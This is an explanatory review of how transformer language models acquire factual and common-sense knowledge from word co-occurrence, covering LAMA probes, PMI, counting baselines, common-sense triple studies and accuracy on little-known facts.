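# What transformer language models learn about the world from words that appear together, and where rare pairings fail

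## Pre-training, co-occurrence and how knowledge is tested

A language model is a computer program that, given part of a sentence, computes how likely each possible word is to fill a gap or come next. The models behind today's chat assistants, like the smaller research models before them, learn to do this from billions or trillions of words of books, web pages and encyclopedia articles. Nobody enters facts into them one by one. A model trained this way will usually complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris", and since about 2019 researchers have argued over what such a completion shows. "Paris" and "France" often appear together in ordinary writing, so a model could produce the right word from that pattern alone, without any internal representation of a city being the seat of a country's government.

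### Learning by predicting words

Most large language models since 2018 are transformers, a neural-network design from 2017. A transformer represents each word internally as a long list of numbers, which it computes using the representations of the other words in the passage. Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers begin with pre-training, the longest stage, in which the model learns to predict tokens in a very large body of text. They may then add fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, for instance to make the model answer questions politely. A base model has been pre-trained but not tuned to follow instructions or converse, so its behavior is the most direct evidence of what a model learns from prediction alone.

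GPT-style models, named after OpenAI's Generative Pre-trained Transformer of 2018, predict each token from the tokens to its left. The probability of a whole passage is then a product, one factor for each token:

p(w₁, …, w_N) = ∏ₜ p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

At every position, the network computes a score for each word in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) objected in *BERT* that this leaves out everything to the right of the gap. Their model, built at Google, learns by filling blanks using the text on both sides. The training program picks 15% of the tokens in each passage at random, and the model has to restore them. The program replaces 80% of the picked tokens with a special blank marker and 10% with a random token, and leaves the rest unchanged. The mixture helps because the blank marker never appears in fine-tuning,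 so a model trained only on blanks would face unfamiliar input there. The training text came to about 3.3 billion words, 2.5 billion from English Wikipedia and the rest from books.

Under both objectives, the penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual word. If a model gives "Paris" one chance in a thousand after "The capital of France is", the penalty is about 10 bits. If training raises the chance to one in ten, the penalty drops to 3.3 bits, whether the model has learned what a capital is or only that "Paris" is common near "France". Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, add that models also tend to learn the co-occurrence first, because neural networks learn simple statistical patterns faster than abstract ones.

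However, pre-training penalises a model for favouring a commonly paired word over the word that comes next. A model that favours "Toronto" incurs a higher loss each time the text reads "The capital of Canada is Ottawa", and enough such sentences push it to learn the finer distinction. When a fact appears in only a handful of sentences, the model gets few such corrections and may keep favouring the more common pairing. This is the reason to expect errors on rare pairings in particular.

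### Facts as triples, and tests that hide a word

To score a model's knowledge of a fact, researchers usually write the fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Canada, capital, Ottawa). A knowledge base is a collection of triples, and the best known is Wikidata, the volunteer-edited companion of Wikipedia. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) used triples to test language models. They wrote a template by hand for each relation, such as "[subject] was born in [object]", then filled in the subject and left the object blank. A sentence like "Dante was born in ___" is called a cloze probe, after a fill-in-the-blank exercise that dates from 1953. The model ranks about 21,000 candidate words, and the score depends on how high it ranks the correct one.

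They count a model as knowing a fact if it fills the blank correctly. They regard the result as a lower bound, since rewording the sentence sometimes gets a better answer from the same model. But the definition is also generous, because a model passes the test even if it puts "Florence" after "Dante" only because the two names often appear together. BERT did well enough on these probes to make it worth debating whether such answers count as knowledge. In *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models*, Safavi and Koutra (2021) trace much of the disagreement that followed to research groups setting different standards for what a model should "know", and so reaching different conclusions from similar behaviour. Safavi and Koutra also wanted researchers to settle how much overlap between the training text and the test a fair probe can allow.

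Birthplaces and capitals are facts about named people and places, whereas common-sense knowledge concerns kinds of things and everyday events, such as that birds fly and food can go rotten. Common-sense knowledge can also be written as triples, such as (food, capable of, go rotten), which comes from ConceptNet, a large collection of everyday knowledge built mainly from sentences that volunteers contributed. The difference matters for a learner that has only text. An encyclopedia states where Dante was born because readers may not know, but Ilievski, Oltramari and colleagues (2021) point out in *Dimensions of Commonsense Knowledge* that speakers normally omit what they can assume everyone knows, so text may state the most familiar truths least often. A model that lacks a fact about a named person or place has probably seen too little text about them, while it can lack a common-sense fact because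 people already know it and rarely write it down.

### Counting words that appear together

A co-occurrence count is the number of times two words or names appear in the same stretch of text. The researcher chooses the stretch, such as a whole document or a window of a few words. In *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, Kang and Choi (2023) counted the documents that contain both names, because sliding a window across an 800-gigabyte collection would have taken too much computation.

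Raw counts favour common words, which turn up near everything. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, corrects for this by comparing how often two words appear together with how often they would if each were scattered at random:

PMI(x, y) = log₂ [ P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y)) ]

A score of zero means that the two words appear together as often as chance predicts, and each additional point doubles that frequency. *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography* (Church and Hanks, 1990) applied a close variant of the measure to dictionary-making. In 15 million words of news-agency text, "doctors" and "nurses" scored 10.7, while "doctor" and "with" scored 0.96, although "with" was about 300 times as frequent as "nurses".

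The two measures can give different results. Suppose that 2,000 documents in a collection of 100,000 mention Canada. The pair counts in the table come from a diagram that Kang and Choi label as hypothetical, and the totals are invented to go with them.

| City | Documents naming the city | Documents naming it and Canada | Expected by chance | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto | 5,000 | 246 | 100 | log₂ 2.46 = 1.30 |
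| Ottawa | 200 | 19 | 4 | log₂ 4.75 = 2.25 |

The number of shared documents expected by chance is 0.02 × 0.05 × 100,000 = 100 for Toronto and 0.02 × 0.002 × 100,000 = 4 for Ottawa. Filling in "The capital of Canada is ___" by raw counts gives Toronto. PMI gives the correct answer, Ottawa, but only by accident, because neither calculation uses the word "capital". If the sentence is changed to "The largest city in Canada is ___", the rankings stay the same, so the raw count gives the right answer and PMI the wrong one.

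PMI is unreliable for rare words. If a village appears in a single document, and that document mentions Canada, we would expect 0.02 shared documents by chance but observe one. The ratio of 50 gives a PMI of 5.64, far above Ottawa's. Church and Hanks therefore ignored pairs that they had seen five times or fewer. PMI is also the same in both directions, so it can't show the direction of a relation such as "is the capital of". Church and Hanks kept track of word order in their variant because it carried information. In 44 million words of 1988 news text, "doctors" came shortly before "nurses" 99 times and shortly after it 10 times.

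Most of the different words in a text appear only a few times. Zipf's law, named after the American linguist George Kingsley Zipf, holds that a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. If the most common word makes up 6% of a text, the tenth makes up about 0.6%, and the ten-thousandth appears about six times in a million words. Names of people and places follow a similar pattern, with a few appearing very often and a very large number appearing only a few times each. These many rare names and facts are called the long tail. Church and Hanks estimated that a million-word corpus gave lexicographers reliable evidence for only some uses of about 4,000 dictionary entries, when standard dictionaries had twenty times as many.

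As words get rarer, the frequency of their pairings falls much faster than the frequency of the words themselves. Two words that each appear ten times in a million would, by chance, stand next to each other once in ten billion words. BERT was trained on 3.3 billion words, where the expected number is a third of one occurrence. So when a pair of uncommon words has a count of zero, the combination may be absurd, or it may be ordinary and nobody happened to write it down.

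### The company words keep

The idea that such counts carry meaning predates the computers able to collect them. Harris (1954), in *Distributional Structure*, proposed that differences in meaning go with differences in distribution, the sum of the surroundings in which a word occurs. "Oculist" and "eye-doctor" fit into nearly all the same sentences, while "oculist" and "lawyer" share only some surroundings. Harris took the amount of difference as a rough measure of how far the meanings differ. Three years later, J.R. Firth wrote the line that textbooks still repeat, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps". One of his examples was that in English, cows go with milk and milking, but tigresses do not.

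Appearing together and sharing neighbours are different kinds of evidence that two words are related. "Cow" and "milk" often appear in the same sentence, while "oculist" and "eye-doctor" seldom do because a writer usually picks one or the other. However, "oculist" and "eye-doctor" appear near many of the same words. A learner that uses shared neighbours can therefore relate words it has never seen together, which a table of pair counts cannot do directly.

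Brunila and LaViolette (2022) reread Harris and Firth in *What company do words keep?* and found that the two also disagreed about what counts as a word's company. Harris wanted to describe language completely without appealing to meaning or the outside world. Firth included the speakers, the objects around them and what they were doing. A model trained only on text is closer to Harris's account, because it has only the surrounding words to learn from.

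The idea became an engineering method in the early 2010s with word vectors. Programs such as word2vec and GloVe give each word a vector, a list of a few hundred numbers, and adjust these lists until they reflect which words occur near which. Arithmetic on the vectors can complete analogies. If you subtract the vector for "France" from the one for "Paris" and add the one for "Italy", the nearest word is often "Rome". The mathematics suggests that these analogies come from co-occurrence statistics and don't require a grasp of the relation "capital of". *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) builds on the result that these programs learn only the strongest patterns in a co-occurrence table that is approximately the PMI table. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) derives the analogies themselves from these statistics.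 With vectors computed from Wikipedia counts for 10,000 words, analogies worked better when the calculation started from the logarithm of the counts, as PMI does, than from the raw counts.

Transformers are more complicated than word2vec because they represent a word differently in each sentence, but they share some of the same structure. In a simplified data set of animals and plants, *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) found that learning to predict the next word was enough to separate the two groups without labels. Phrases such as "the organism that grows roots is" are followed by words from one group and not the other, and the word vectors separate accordingly. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) extends the account to hierarchies of concepts. Words that are close together in a taxonomy co-occur more than chance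 predicts, and the excess fades quickly with distance. According to *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026), averages over the whole training text describe much of how a transformer changes early in training, which leaves room for something else to develop later.

### Associations or relations

A model that correctly names Ottawa as the capital of Canada may have stored only an association, which makes "Ottawa" likely when "Canada" and "capital" are nearby. Or it may have stored a relation between Canada and Ottawa that it can use in ways the training text never showed. The line between the two is not sharp, because many associations together can behave like a relation, as the example of the vectors shows. The two hypotheses differ in how far they predict the model's correct answers will extend to new uses.

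Zhang and colleagues tried to produce each kind of learning on purpose. They invented 20 pairs of facts about fictional places, for example that the capital of Andoria is Copperton and that Copperton is famous for its lion. They fine-tuned one set of models, including Meta's LLaMA 3 and Google's Gemma, on plain statements of these facts in ten different wordings. They gave another set the facts only indirectly. A passage would assign a colour to each of several cities and then state that the capital of Andoria had the colour green. The model had to work out which city was meant, and the right city appeared no more often than the wrong ones.

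The 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model scored 100% on simple questions after either kind of training. On multiple-choice questions about the same facts, it scored 58% after training on plain statements and 99% after training on the indirect passages. On questions that join two facts, such as which animal the capital of Andoria is famous for, the scores were 39% and 93%, respectively. The models trained on plain statements also gave "Copperton" nearly the same probability after "The capital city of Andoria is not" as after the sentence without "not", as one would expect if they had learned a bare association. Undoing the fine-tuning layer by layer supported this interpretation. In these models, simple answers depended on the middle layers of the network, while multiple-choice performance depended on the lowest third after either kind of training.

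The experiment is good evidence that the two kinds of learning exist and that a simple question cannot tell them apart, but weaker evidence about what pre-training produces. It used only twenty pairs of invented facts in ten wordings, while Paris appears in thousands of contexts in pre-training data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this variety of contexts may be how pre-training succeeds with common facts. The indirect passages may also have helped by giving the models practice in working things out. The plain statements seem to have taught more than associations, since accuracy on a four-way choice was 58%, well above the 25% expected from guessing. A single model could learn relations for well-documented facts and little more than associations for rarely mentioned ones.

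A correct answer to "The capital of Canada is ___" is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned more than which words appear together. A model that gives Ottawa for the capital and Toronto for the largest city might still be relying on how often three words appear together, such as "Canada", "capital" and "Ottawa". More informative tests separate how often words appear together from whether a statement is true. For instance, they add a "not" that reverses the meaning but keeps the neighbouring words, or ask for the fact in reverse, as in "Ottawa is the capital of ___".

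## What BERT could fill in, and what word counts alone can fill in

Petroni and colleagues called their set of cloze probes LAMA, short for Language Model Analysis, and many later studies reused it. In one of them, Kang and Choi worked out how many of LAMA's blanks they could fill using word counts alone.

### The LAMA probe

Petroni and colleagues took their facts from four sources. The largest set contains 34,039 Wikidata triples covering 41 relations, such as a person's native language or a product's manufacturer. Another 5,527 facts are birthplaces, birth dates and places of death from Wikipedia. ConceptNet supplied 11,458 common-sense triples, and for each of these they blanked out the object in a sentence a volunteer had contributed, instead of writing a template. The last 305 items were reading-comprehension questions rewritten as statements with a blank. For example, "Who developed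 the theory of relativity?" became "The theory of relativity was developed by ___".

Every answer is a single token, because scoring longer answers needs extra settings that would complicate the comparison. The models' word lists had very different lengths, about 800,000 entries for an older model called ELMo and 30,000 for BERT, and a correct word has more competitors on a longer list. Petroni and colleagues therefore kept only the words that all the lists shared, which left the 21,000 or so candidates. The score, precision at one, is the percentage of blanks for which the correct word ranks first. When a subject has several correct answers, as a country has several neighbours, the scoring program removes the others before it ranks the one being tested. The Wikidata score is an average over relations, so each relation counts equally regardless of how many facts it has.

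The table compares BERT-large, the larger of the study's two BERT models, with a rule that ignores the subject and always gives the word most often correct for that relation in the test.

| Facts | Number | Same answer every time | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata, all relations | 34,039 | 22.0% | 32.3% |
| One-to-one, such as capitals | 937 | 1.8% | 74.5% |
| Many-to-one, such as native language | 20,006 | 23.9% | 34.2% |
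| Many-to-many, such as diplomatic relations | 13,096 | 22.0% | 24.3% |
| Births and deaths | 5,527 | 4.4% | 10.5% |
| ConceptNet | 11,458 | 4.8% | 19.2% |

The fixed rule does well when a few answers cover many cases. On many-to-many relations, BERT-large beat it by only about two points, so that score is weak evidence that the subject affected BERT's answer. On one-to-one relations, where a fixed answer is almost never right, BERT-large was ahead by more than 70 points. But that group has only two relations, both about capitals, which are among the best-documented facts.

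Petroni and colleagues also tested a conventional program that extracts triples from sentences. They gave it Wikipedia sentences that state the facts and helped it match up the names. It scored 33.8% on the Wikidata facts, hardly better than BERT-large, which relied only on what it had retained from training.

BERT-large correctly completed "The native language of Mammootty is ___", about an Indian film actor, with Malayalam, which it gave a probability of about 0.8. For "Hamburg Airport is named after ___", its top three words were Hess, Hermann and Schmidt. Hamburg came fourth, even though it appears in the sentence, and all four had probabilities below 0.001. The wrong words are at least names an airport might have, and Petroni and colleagues found that BERT-large's mistakes are generally of the right type.

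Several of the common-sense answers marked wrong were reasonable. BERT-large completed "A pond is for ___" with "swimming" where the answer key has "fish", and "Birds have ___" with "wings" where the key has "feathers". The 19.2% score therefore understates what the model had learned about everyday things, by an amount nobody measured. Other answers were real errors, such as ranking both "cry" and "die" above "laugh" after "Joke would make you want to".

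Petroni and colleagues warned that BERT might be getting its correct answers from co-occurrence patterns. They also found that BERT-large was right more often when the answer was a common word in its training text, while how often the subject appeared made no such difference.

### Filling the same blanks by counting

Kang and Choi could test the suspicion directly, because the open models GPT-Neo and GPT-J were trained on a public collection of text called the Pile. They filled the blanks in LAMA's Wikidata facts using their counts of the documents in which two words appear together. Their simplest rule picks the word that appears in the most documents with the subject.

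The rule chooses from a list of candidates, and its results depend heavily on that list. In the strictest setting, Kang and Choi allowed only words that are the correct answer to some question about the same relation. For a question about a capital, this excludes Vancouver before the counting starts, though Toronto might remain as the capital of Ontario. With such lists, counting recovered about 60% of the facts. GPT-J, which has six billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), did about as well when it chose from the same lists. BERT-large's 32.3% isn't comparable because BERT had to choose from 21,000 words.

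A LAMA score of 60% under these conditions therefore doesn't show that a model has learned more than the counts and which words suit the relation. It also doesn't show that GPT-J works by counting, because two methods can reach the same score by getting different facts right, and the candidate list helps both.

Kang and Choi grouped the facts by what share of the documents naming the subject also name the correct answer. The smaller the share, the less often the models were right. This held for every model size they tried, from 125 million to six billion parameters. It also held for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, though for those models the Pile was only a stand-in for OpenAI's own training text. Fine-tuning on 70% of the facts raised scores on the remaining 30% and nearly erased the differences between small and large models, but accuracy still fell as the share fell. Even facts stated outright in the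 fine-tuning examples were harder for the models to recall if the pairing was rare in the Pile.

### Where the wrong answers come from

Kang and Choi list some of GPT-J's mistakes with the number of documents that mention both the subject and each answer. GPT-J said Tim Mitchell was born in London (246 documents) instead of Detroit (19), placed the film *La Promesse* in France (3,420) instead of Belgium (87), and named Google (5,167) as the owner of Bell Labs instead of Nokia (1,744).

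In 38% of its errors, GPT-J chose a word that appeared with the subject more often than the correct answer did. The share was 95% where the correct answer almost never appeared with the subject, and zero where it appeared in every document that named the subject. Part of that range is arithmetic, since no word can appear with the subject more often than an answer found in all of its documents, while nearly any well-known word will appear with it more often than an answer found in almost none.

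Counting can explain at most 38% of GPT-J's errors, leaving aside ties. A program that relied on counts alone would err only by choosing a word that appeared with the subject more often than the correct answer did. In the other 62%, GPT-J passed over a correct answer that appeared with the subject at least as often as the word it chose, so something other than the pair count led it to the wrong word.

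The errors on rare pairings don't look random. Where the correct answer appeared in about 1% of the documents mentioning the subject, GPT-J's answer appeared in 26% of them on average. It is unclear whether GPT-J favored words associated with the particular subject or words that are common everywhere. London would be a likely guess for almost anybody's birthplace, France for any film's country, and Google for any technology firm's owner.

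Kang and Choi then tried to reduce this tendency through fine-tuning. Within each relation, they dropped the 10%, 30% or 50% of fine-tuning facts whose subject and answer appear together most often, and compared the result with dropping the same number at random. With half the facts gone, GPT-J learned more of the rare facts in the original fine-tuning set and fewer of the frequent ones. On facts it had not seen in fine-tuning, it did no better than after random removal. This is disappointing for the method but weaker evidence about the tendency itself, because fine-tuning on other people's birthplaces can't teach a model where Tim Mitchell was born if it didn't learn that from the Pile.

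### Two objections

The first objection is that a model that learned the relation properly, from many statements of it, would also do better on pairs with high counts, because the documents that name both Canada and Ottawa include most of those that state that Ottawa is the capital. Famous subjects also have more documents of every sort, and models do worse on little-known names in general. Kang and Choi's evidence is a correlation, so it fits a model that learned the relation as well as one that relies on how often the words appear together. To tell the two apart, researchers have to change the training text and see how the answers change, as some later did.

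The other objection is that a single hand-written sentence understates what the model knows. Adolphs, Dhuliawala and Hofmann (2021), in *How to Query Language Models?*, put worked examples before each blank. Given "Rodmarton is a ___", BERT-large offered "farmer" and "businessman", but Rodmarton is a village in south-west England. When the prompt first stated that M.S.I. Airport is an airport, the model's top two words became "town" and "village". With "Nantmor is a village" in front, it gave "village" a probability of 75%.

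Ten such examples, chosen for their similarity to the subject, raised BERT-large's score on the Wikidata facts from 32.5% to 44.8%, slightly beating an earlier method that combined up to 40 rewordings of each question. Some of the gain came from making up for poor templates. LAMA's sentence about religion, "is affiliated with the ___ religion", calls for an adjective such as "Islamic", while the answer key has nouns such as "Islam". Five examples raised the score on that relation by 70 points. Examples can also give the answer away, as the Nantmor sentence does. Ten examples for "is located in ___", where the answers are continents, will name most of the continents, which narrows BERT's choices much as Kang and Choi's candidate lists did for the counting rule.

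The gains were smaller or absent elsewhere. Accuracy rose from 19.5% to 22.0% on ConceptNet, but fell by about 8 points on "is the capital of" and from 10.5% to 7.0% on births and deaths. Adolphs and colleagues suggest that the last drop occurred because BERT had been guessing places from people's names, such as Italy for someone with an Italian-sounding name, and the examples disrupted those guesses. If they are right, LAMA's score isn't strictly a lower bound on knowledge. Although it leaves out facts that a better question would bring out, it also includes lucky guesses about people BERT has learned nothing about.

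### Asking a model whether a common-sense triple is true

ConceptNet's facts were hard to test as fill-in-the-blank questions because many words could fit each blank. In *Commonsense Knowledge Mining from Pretrained Models*, Feldman, Davison and Rush (2019) instead used BERT-large to score the plausibility of complete triples, such as (ferret, at location, pet store).

Their program first writes the triple as several sentences, using different templates and small grammatical changes, and keeps the one that a small GPT-2 model finds most natural. "A musician can play a musical instrument" wins over "musician can playing musical instrument". BERT-large then scores the triple with a version of PMI, using its own probabilities in place of counts:

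PMI(tail, head | relation) = log p(tail | head, relation) − log p(tail | relation)

For the ferret, the first term is the probability of "pet store" in "You are likely to find a ferret in the ___". The second is its probability when "ferret" is also blank. The difference measures how much naming the ferret raises the probability of "pet store", so common places don't score well with every animal. The program also computes the score in the other direction, hiding the head ("ferret") instead of the tail ("pet store"), and averages the two.

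On 2,400 ConceptNet triples, half of them valid, this method reached an F1 score (which combines the share of valid triples a method finds with the share of its finds that are valid) of 78.8. The best system trained on 100,000 ConceptNet triples reached 89.2. BERT-large did better on 3,000 candidate triples taken from Wikipedia, where two people rated each method's top 100 from 0 (nonsense) to 4 (generally true). Its picks averaged 3.00, against 2.61 for the best trained system. ConceptNet was easier for the trained systems partly because many of its test triples are rewordings of training triples.

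Neither test often requires a model to distinguish a true relation from a mere association. The invalid ConceptNet triples are made by swapping one element for a random one, so their words rarely belong together. The method's confident mistakes on Wikipedia pair words that do belong together, but under a relation that is wrong or reversed. For example, it rated highly that an atomic nucleus is an atom, that the violin has a viola, and that voter registration requires voting. On the Wikipedia candidates, writing proper sentences made almost no difference compared with just stringing the words together, as in "ferret at location pet store", an approach that averaged 2.95.

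### Training a model to state what it knows

In *COMET*, Bosselut, Rashkin and colleagues (2019) had a model write common-sense triples instead of judging them. They fine-tuned OpenAI's 2018 GPT model to produce the object of a triple from its subject and relation. They used 100,000 triples from ConceptNet and, separately, 710,000 from ATOMIC, a collection about everyday events that records, for example, what a person who goes to the store needs or wants.

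Human judges accepted 91.7% of the model's ConceptNet completions and 77.5% of its ATOMIC completions. Using the same procedure, they accepted 86.2% of ATOMIC's human-written entries. On ATOMIC, they accepted 92.2% of the model's completions about how a person feels after an event and 89.6% of those about the person's intention, but only 53.0% of those about what happens to the person as a result. They accepted 83.9% of the human-written entries about such effects, so the questions themselves don't explain the model's low rate.

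Much of this skill came from the triples, since a copy of the network trained only on them, with no pre-training, still reached 83.5% on ConceptNet. Pre-training made a difference where the triples had little information. In the only training triple about mangoes, people use them for salsa. The pre-trained model completed "mango is a" with "fruit", while the copy without pre-training wrote "spice", a reasonable guess for something used in salsa.

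In *Analyzing Commonsense Emergence in Few-shot Knowledge Models*, Da, Le Bras and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned Google's T5, a model with 11 billion parameters, on only three examples per relation, 69 in all. The data came from an enlarged ATOMIC with 1.33 million triples, and no subject in the test appeared in training. Judges accepted 75.7% of T5's completions, against 86.4% after training on the full collection. Sixty-nine examples can't hold much knowledge about thousands of new subjects, so nearly all of what T5 wrote about them must have come from pre-training. The examples mainly taught it the form of the answer, which Da and colleagues call learning an interface. In their measurements, fine-tuning mostly changed the parts of the network that decide which words to attend to, and barely changed the layers where other researchers think facts are stored.

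GPT-2 XL, a smaller model than GPT-3, reached only 40.1% with three examples, compared with 36.6% with none and 72.5% with full training. Either the smaller model lacked the knowledge or three examples weren't enough to draw it out. The wording of the relation also mattered. Given 30 examples per relation, T5 did worse when Da and colleagues shuffled the phrases, so that "is used for" stood for some other relation, than when they used made-up symbols. That is hard to explain if the model attends only to the subject and the words that usually appear with it. But GPT-3, prompted with three examples, did sometimes answer with a word that often appears with the subject. Asked where one finds a nail, it wrote "hammer", while the fine-tuned T5 wrote "in wall".

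### Which relations came out well

Across these studies, models did best on what texts are likely to state explicitly. *COMET-ATOMIC 2020* (Hwang, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2020), which enlarged ATOMIC, found that language models not trained on such a collection did best on statements of category, such as "a mango is a fruit", and struggled with knowledge that people leave implied. The enlarged collection omits ConceptNet's category relations and its general "related to" links on the ground that language models supply these easily. Those and similar dictionary-like relations make up 90% of ConceptNet's 3.4 million English entries, so a model can score well on ConceptNet as a whole but poorly on its common sense. *Inducing Relational Knowledge from BERT* (2019) similarly found strong results on encyclopedic relations and mixed results on categories and parts.

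Finer comparisons between relations are unreliable. *Why Do Masked Neural Language Models Still Need Common Sense Knowledge?* (2019) reports that BERT-large ranked the correct word first for 28% of opposites, 24% of part-whole triples, 5% of properties and 0.4% of "is a" triples. *Why Do Neural Language Models Still Need Commonsense Knowledge* (2022) reports 22% for "is a" and zero for locations. Both results are for the same size of BERT, so the fiftyfold difference on "is a" most likely comes from how the question was asked.

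### Choosing an answer without reading the question

By 2021 researchers mostly tested language models' common sense with multiple-choice questions, and large models were doing well. Hoffmann, Li and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models*, checked how much of that success depended on the question. They used Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter base model, and scored each answer by the average log-probability of its tokens, first with the question and then without it.

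| Benchmark | Task | Guessing | Answers only | With the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | pick the ending of a short story | 25% | 57.0% | 79.1% |
| PIQA | pick the way to do a household task | 50% | 73.2% | 80.5% |
| WinoGrande | decide which thing a sentence refers to | 50% | 50.8% | 71.1% |
| Social IQa | judge people's feelings and motives | 33% | 36.3% | 50.2% |

On PIQA, Gopher scored about 30 points above guessing, and it got 23 of those points without the question, because the correct answers are likelier pieces of text. A model may need some knowledge of the world to find a wrong answer unlikely, since a silly way of making a lantern is silly whether or not one knows that the task is to make a lantern. But the score is weak evidence that the model can connect an answer to a situation. WinoGrande is the cleanest test of the four. As the models grew from 44 million to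 280 billion parameters, the answers-only score stayed near 50% while the score with the question rose from 51.3% to 71.1%, so the gain from size can't come from the answers alone.

The scoring method mattered almost as much as the model. For a version with about seven billion parameters, the best and worst choices of formula and wording differed by 19.7 points on HellaSwag and 16.2 on PIQA. Hoffmann and colleagues recommend reporting the gap between the last two columns or scoring answers by PMI, which subtracts the answer's own probability much as Feldman and colleagues' formula does. They also extrapolated that a model would need more than 100 trillion parameters to match people on three of the four benchmarks. Later models, with better data and training, closed most of the gap to human performance at far smaller sizes.

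### What came after these tests

LAMA's format suited models that fill one-token gaps but was awkward to use with chat models. Kang and Choi had to drop the facts whose answers weren't single entries in ChatGPT's vocabulary. For facts about named people and places, researchers now mostly use closed-book questions, which a model answers in its own words from what it learned in training. OpenAI's SimpleQA, a well-known set from 2024, separates wrong answers from cases where the model declines to answer. Other groups modified LAMA's sentences, for instance by inserting "not".

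Tests of common sense moved from checking single triples towards checking whether a model could use them. *ChatGPT is a Knowledgeable but Inexperienced Solver* (2023) had ChatGPT answer a question, write down the everyday facts it would need, and then answer again with those facts in view. ChatGPT could produce most of the facts accurately, so the weak point had moved from having the knowledge to choosing and applying the right facts.

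Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, measured how much people agree in their judgments of a statement, instead of assuming that one answer key fits everyone. They compared models with people on that basis, treating a model sometimes as an individual and sometimes as a simulator of a group. In such a test, "A pond is for swimming" would count as wrong only to the extent that people reject it.

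## Little-known people, places and papers

LAMA was limited to single-token answers, which excluded most obscure names. Closed-book questions have no such limit, and in late 2022 two research groups used them to measure how far a model's accuracy falls when a question is about something little known.

### Counting the documents behind an answer

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, used the same measure as Kang and Choi, the number of training documents that name both the subject and the answer. Their program matched names in the text to entries in a knowledge base and took about three weeks to process 2.1 terabytes of training text, including the Pile. The questions came from TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, and Natural Questions, a set of people's Google searches.

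BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when about ten of its training documents mentioned both the question's subject and the answer, and more than 55% when about 10,000 did. On questions with more than 100,000 such documents, it was also over four times as accurate as a smaller BLOOM model with 560 million parameters.

People who answered Natural Questions with the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them did best on the questions whose subject and answer shared the fewest documents, so the rare questions were not simply harder. The models' accuracy rose with the number of documents that name the subject, and with the number that name the answer, but both relationships disappeared among questions whose subject and answer shared fewer than five documents. The fame of one name alone therefore didn't explain the results. BERT may therefore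 have done better on common answers, as Petroni and colleagues found, because those answers share more documents with other names.

Kandpal and colleagues also changed the training text. They picked 100 TriviaQA questions from each frequency range, deleted every document that named the pair, and trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on what remained, about 70% of the original collection. The new model did much worse than one trained on the full collection on questions that originally had many documents, and both did badly on questions that had few. This shows that the documents cause the correct answers, which a correlation like Kang and Choi's can't establish. But the deletion removed documents that merely mention both names as well as documents that state the fact. When the researchers read 300 of the deleted documents, only 33% contained enough information to answer the question,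 so the experiment doesn't show how much the rest contributed.

Adding more text of the same sort would probably not help much, because different collections cover much the same facts. The numbers of relevant documents for TriviaQA questions in five collections had rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. Larger models do better, but accuracy improves slowly with size. Kandpal and colleagues extended BLOOM's trend on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents and estimated that a model would need 10¹⁸ parameters to match people. The paper's introduction gives 10¹⁵ instead, which is about 600 times the size of the largest open model that researchers had tested by mid-2026.

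### Page views as a measure of fame

Counting documents requires access to the training text, which most companies keep private. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) instead used the monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page. Its test, PopQA, has about 14,000 questions on 16 relations, made from Wikidata triples with templates such as "Who was the director of ___?". Page views are a rougher measure than document counts, but anyone can look them up before asking the question.

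The best model, a version of GPT-3, answered 35% of all questions correctly. On the 4,000 questions about the least-viewed subjects, it answered 19% correctly, compared with 16% for GPT-Neo with 20 billion parameters and 15% for the six-billion-parameter version. Most of the gain from size was on subjects with more than 10,000 views a month. Mallen and colleagues concluded that larger models mainly learn more about popular subjects, whereas Kandpal and colleagues saw steady improvement on rare facts. The two results are compatible if models improve on rare facts steadily but very slowly.

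Accuracy also depended on the type of fact requested. For "In what country is ___?", accuracy was high and had no clear link to page views, probably because a place's name often indicates its country. For questions about directors, authors and occupations, where names help less, the larger models' accuracy rose clearly with the subject's popularity.

### Trading model size against frequency

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combined size and frequency in one formula. They had 38 models list ten references on each of 24 topics without looking anything up. The topics ranged from "energy", with 8.6 million works in the OpenAlex catalogue, to "school dropout prevention in rural areas", with 32. An automated service compared each reference's title, authors, year, publisher and identifier with real publications. Matches raised the score and contradictions lowered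 it. Smith and colleagues multiplied this score by a rating of the reference's relevance to the topic, which gave a quality score between 0 and 1. One of the five co-founded the checking service, so the other four organised the test of its reliability. In 301 human ratings, the service never accepted an invented reference but missed some real ones.

For 16 models of 1 to 405 billion parameters, they fitted this formula:

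quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

P is the number of parameters in billions. The paper doesn't state the unit, but its scores can be reproduced only if P is in billions. S is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex, a stand-in for how much of the training text deals with it. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and gives 0.5 when z is zero. The fitted constants are α = 1.48, β = 0.46 and γ = −5.19.

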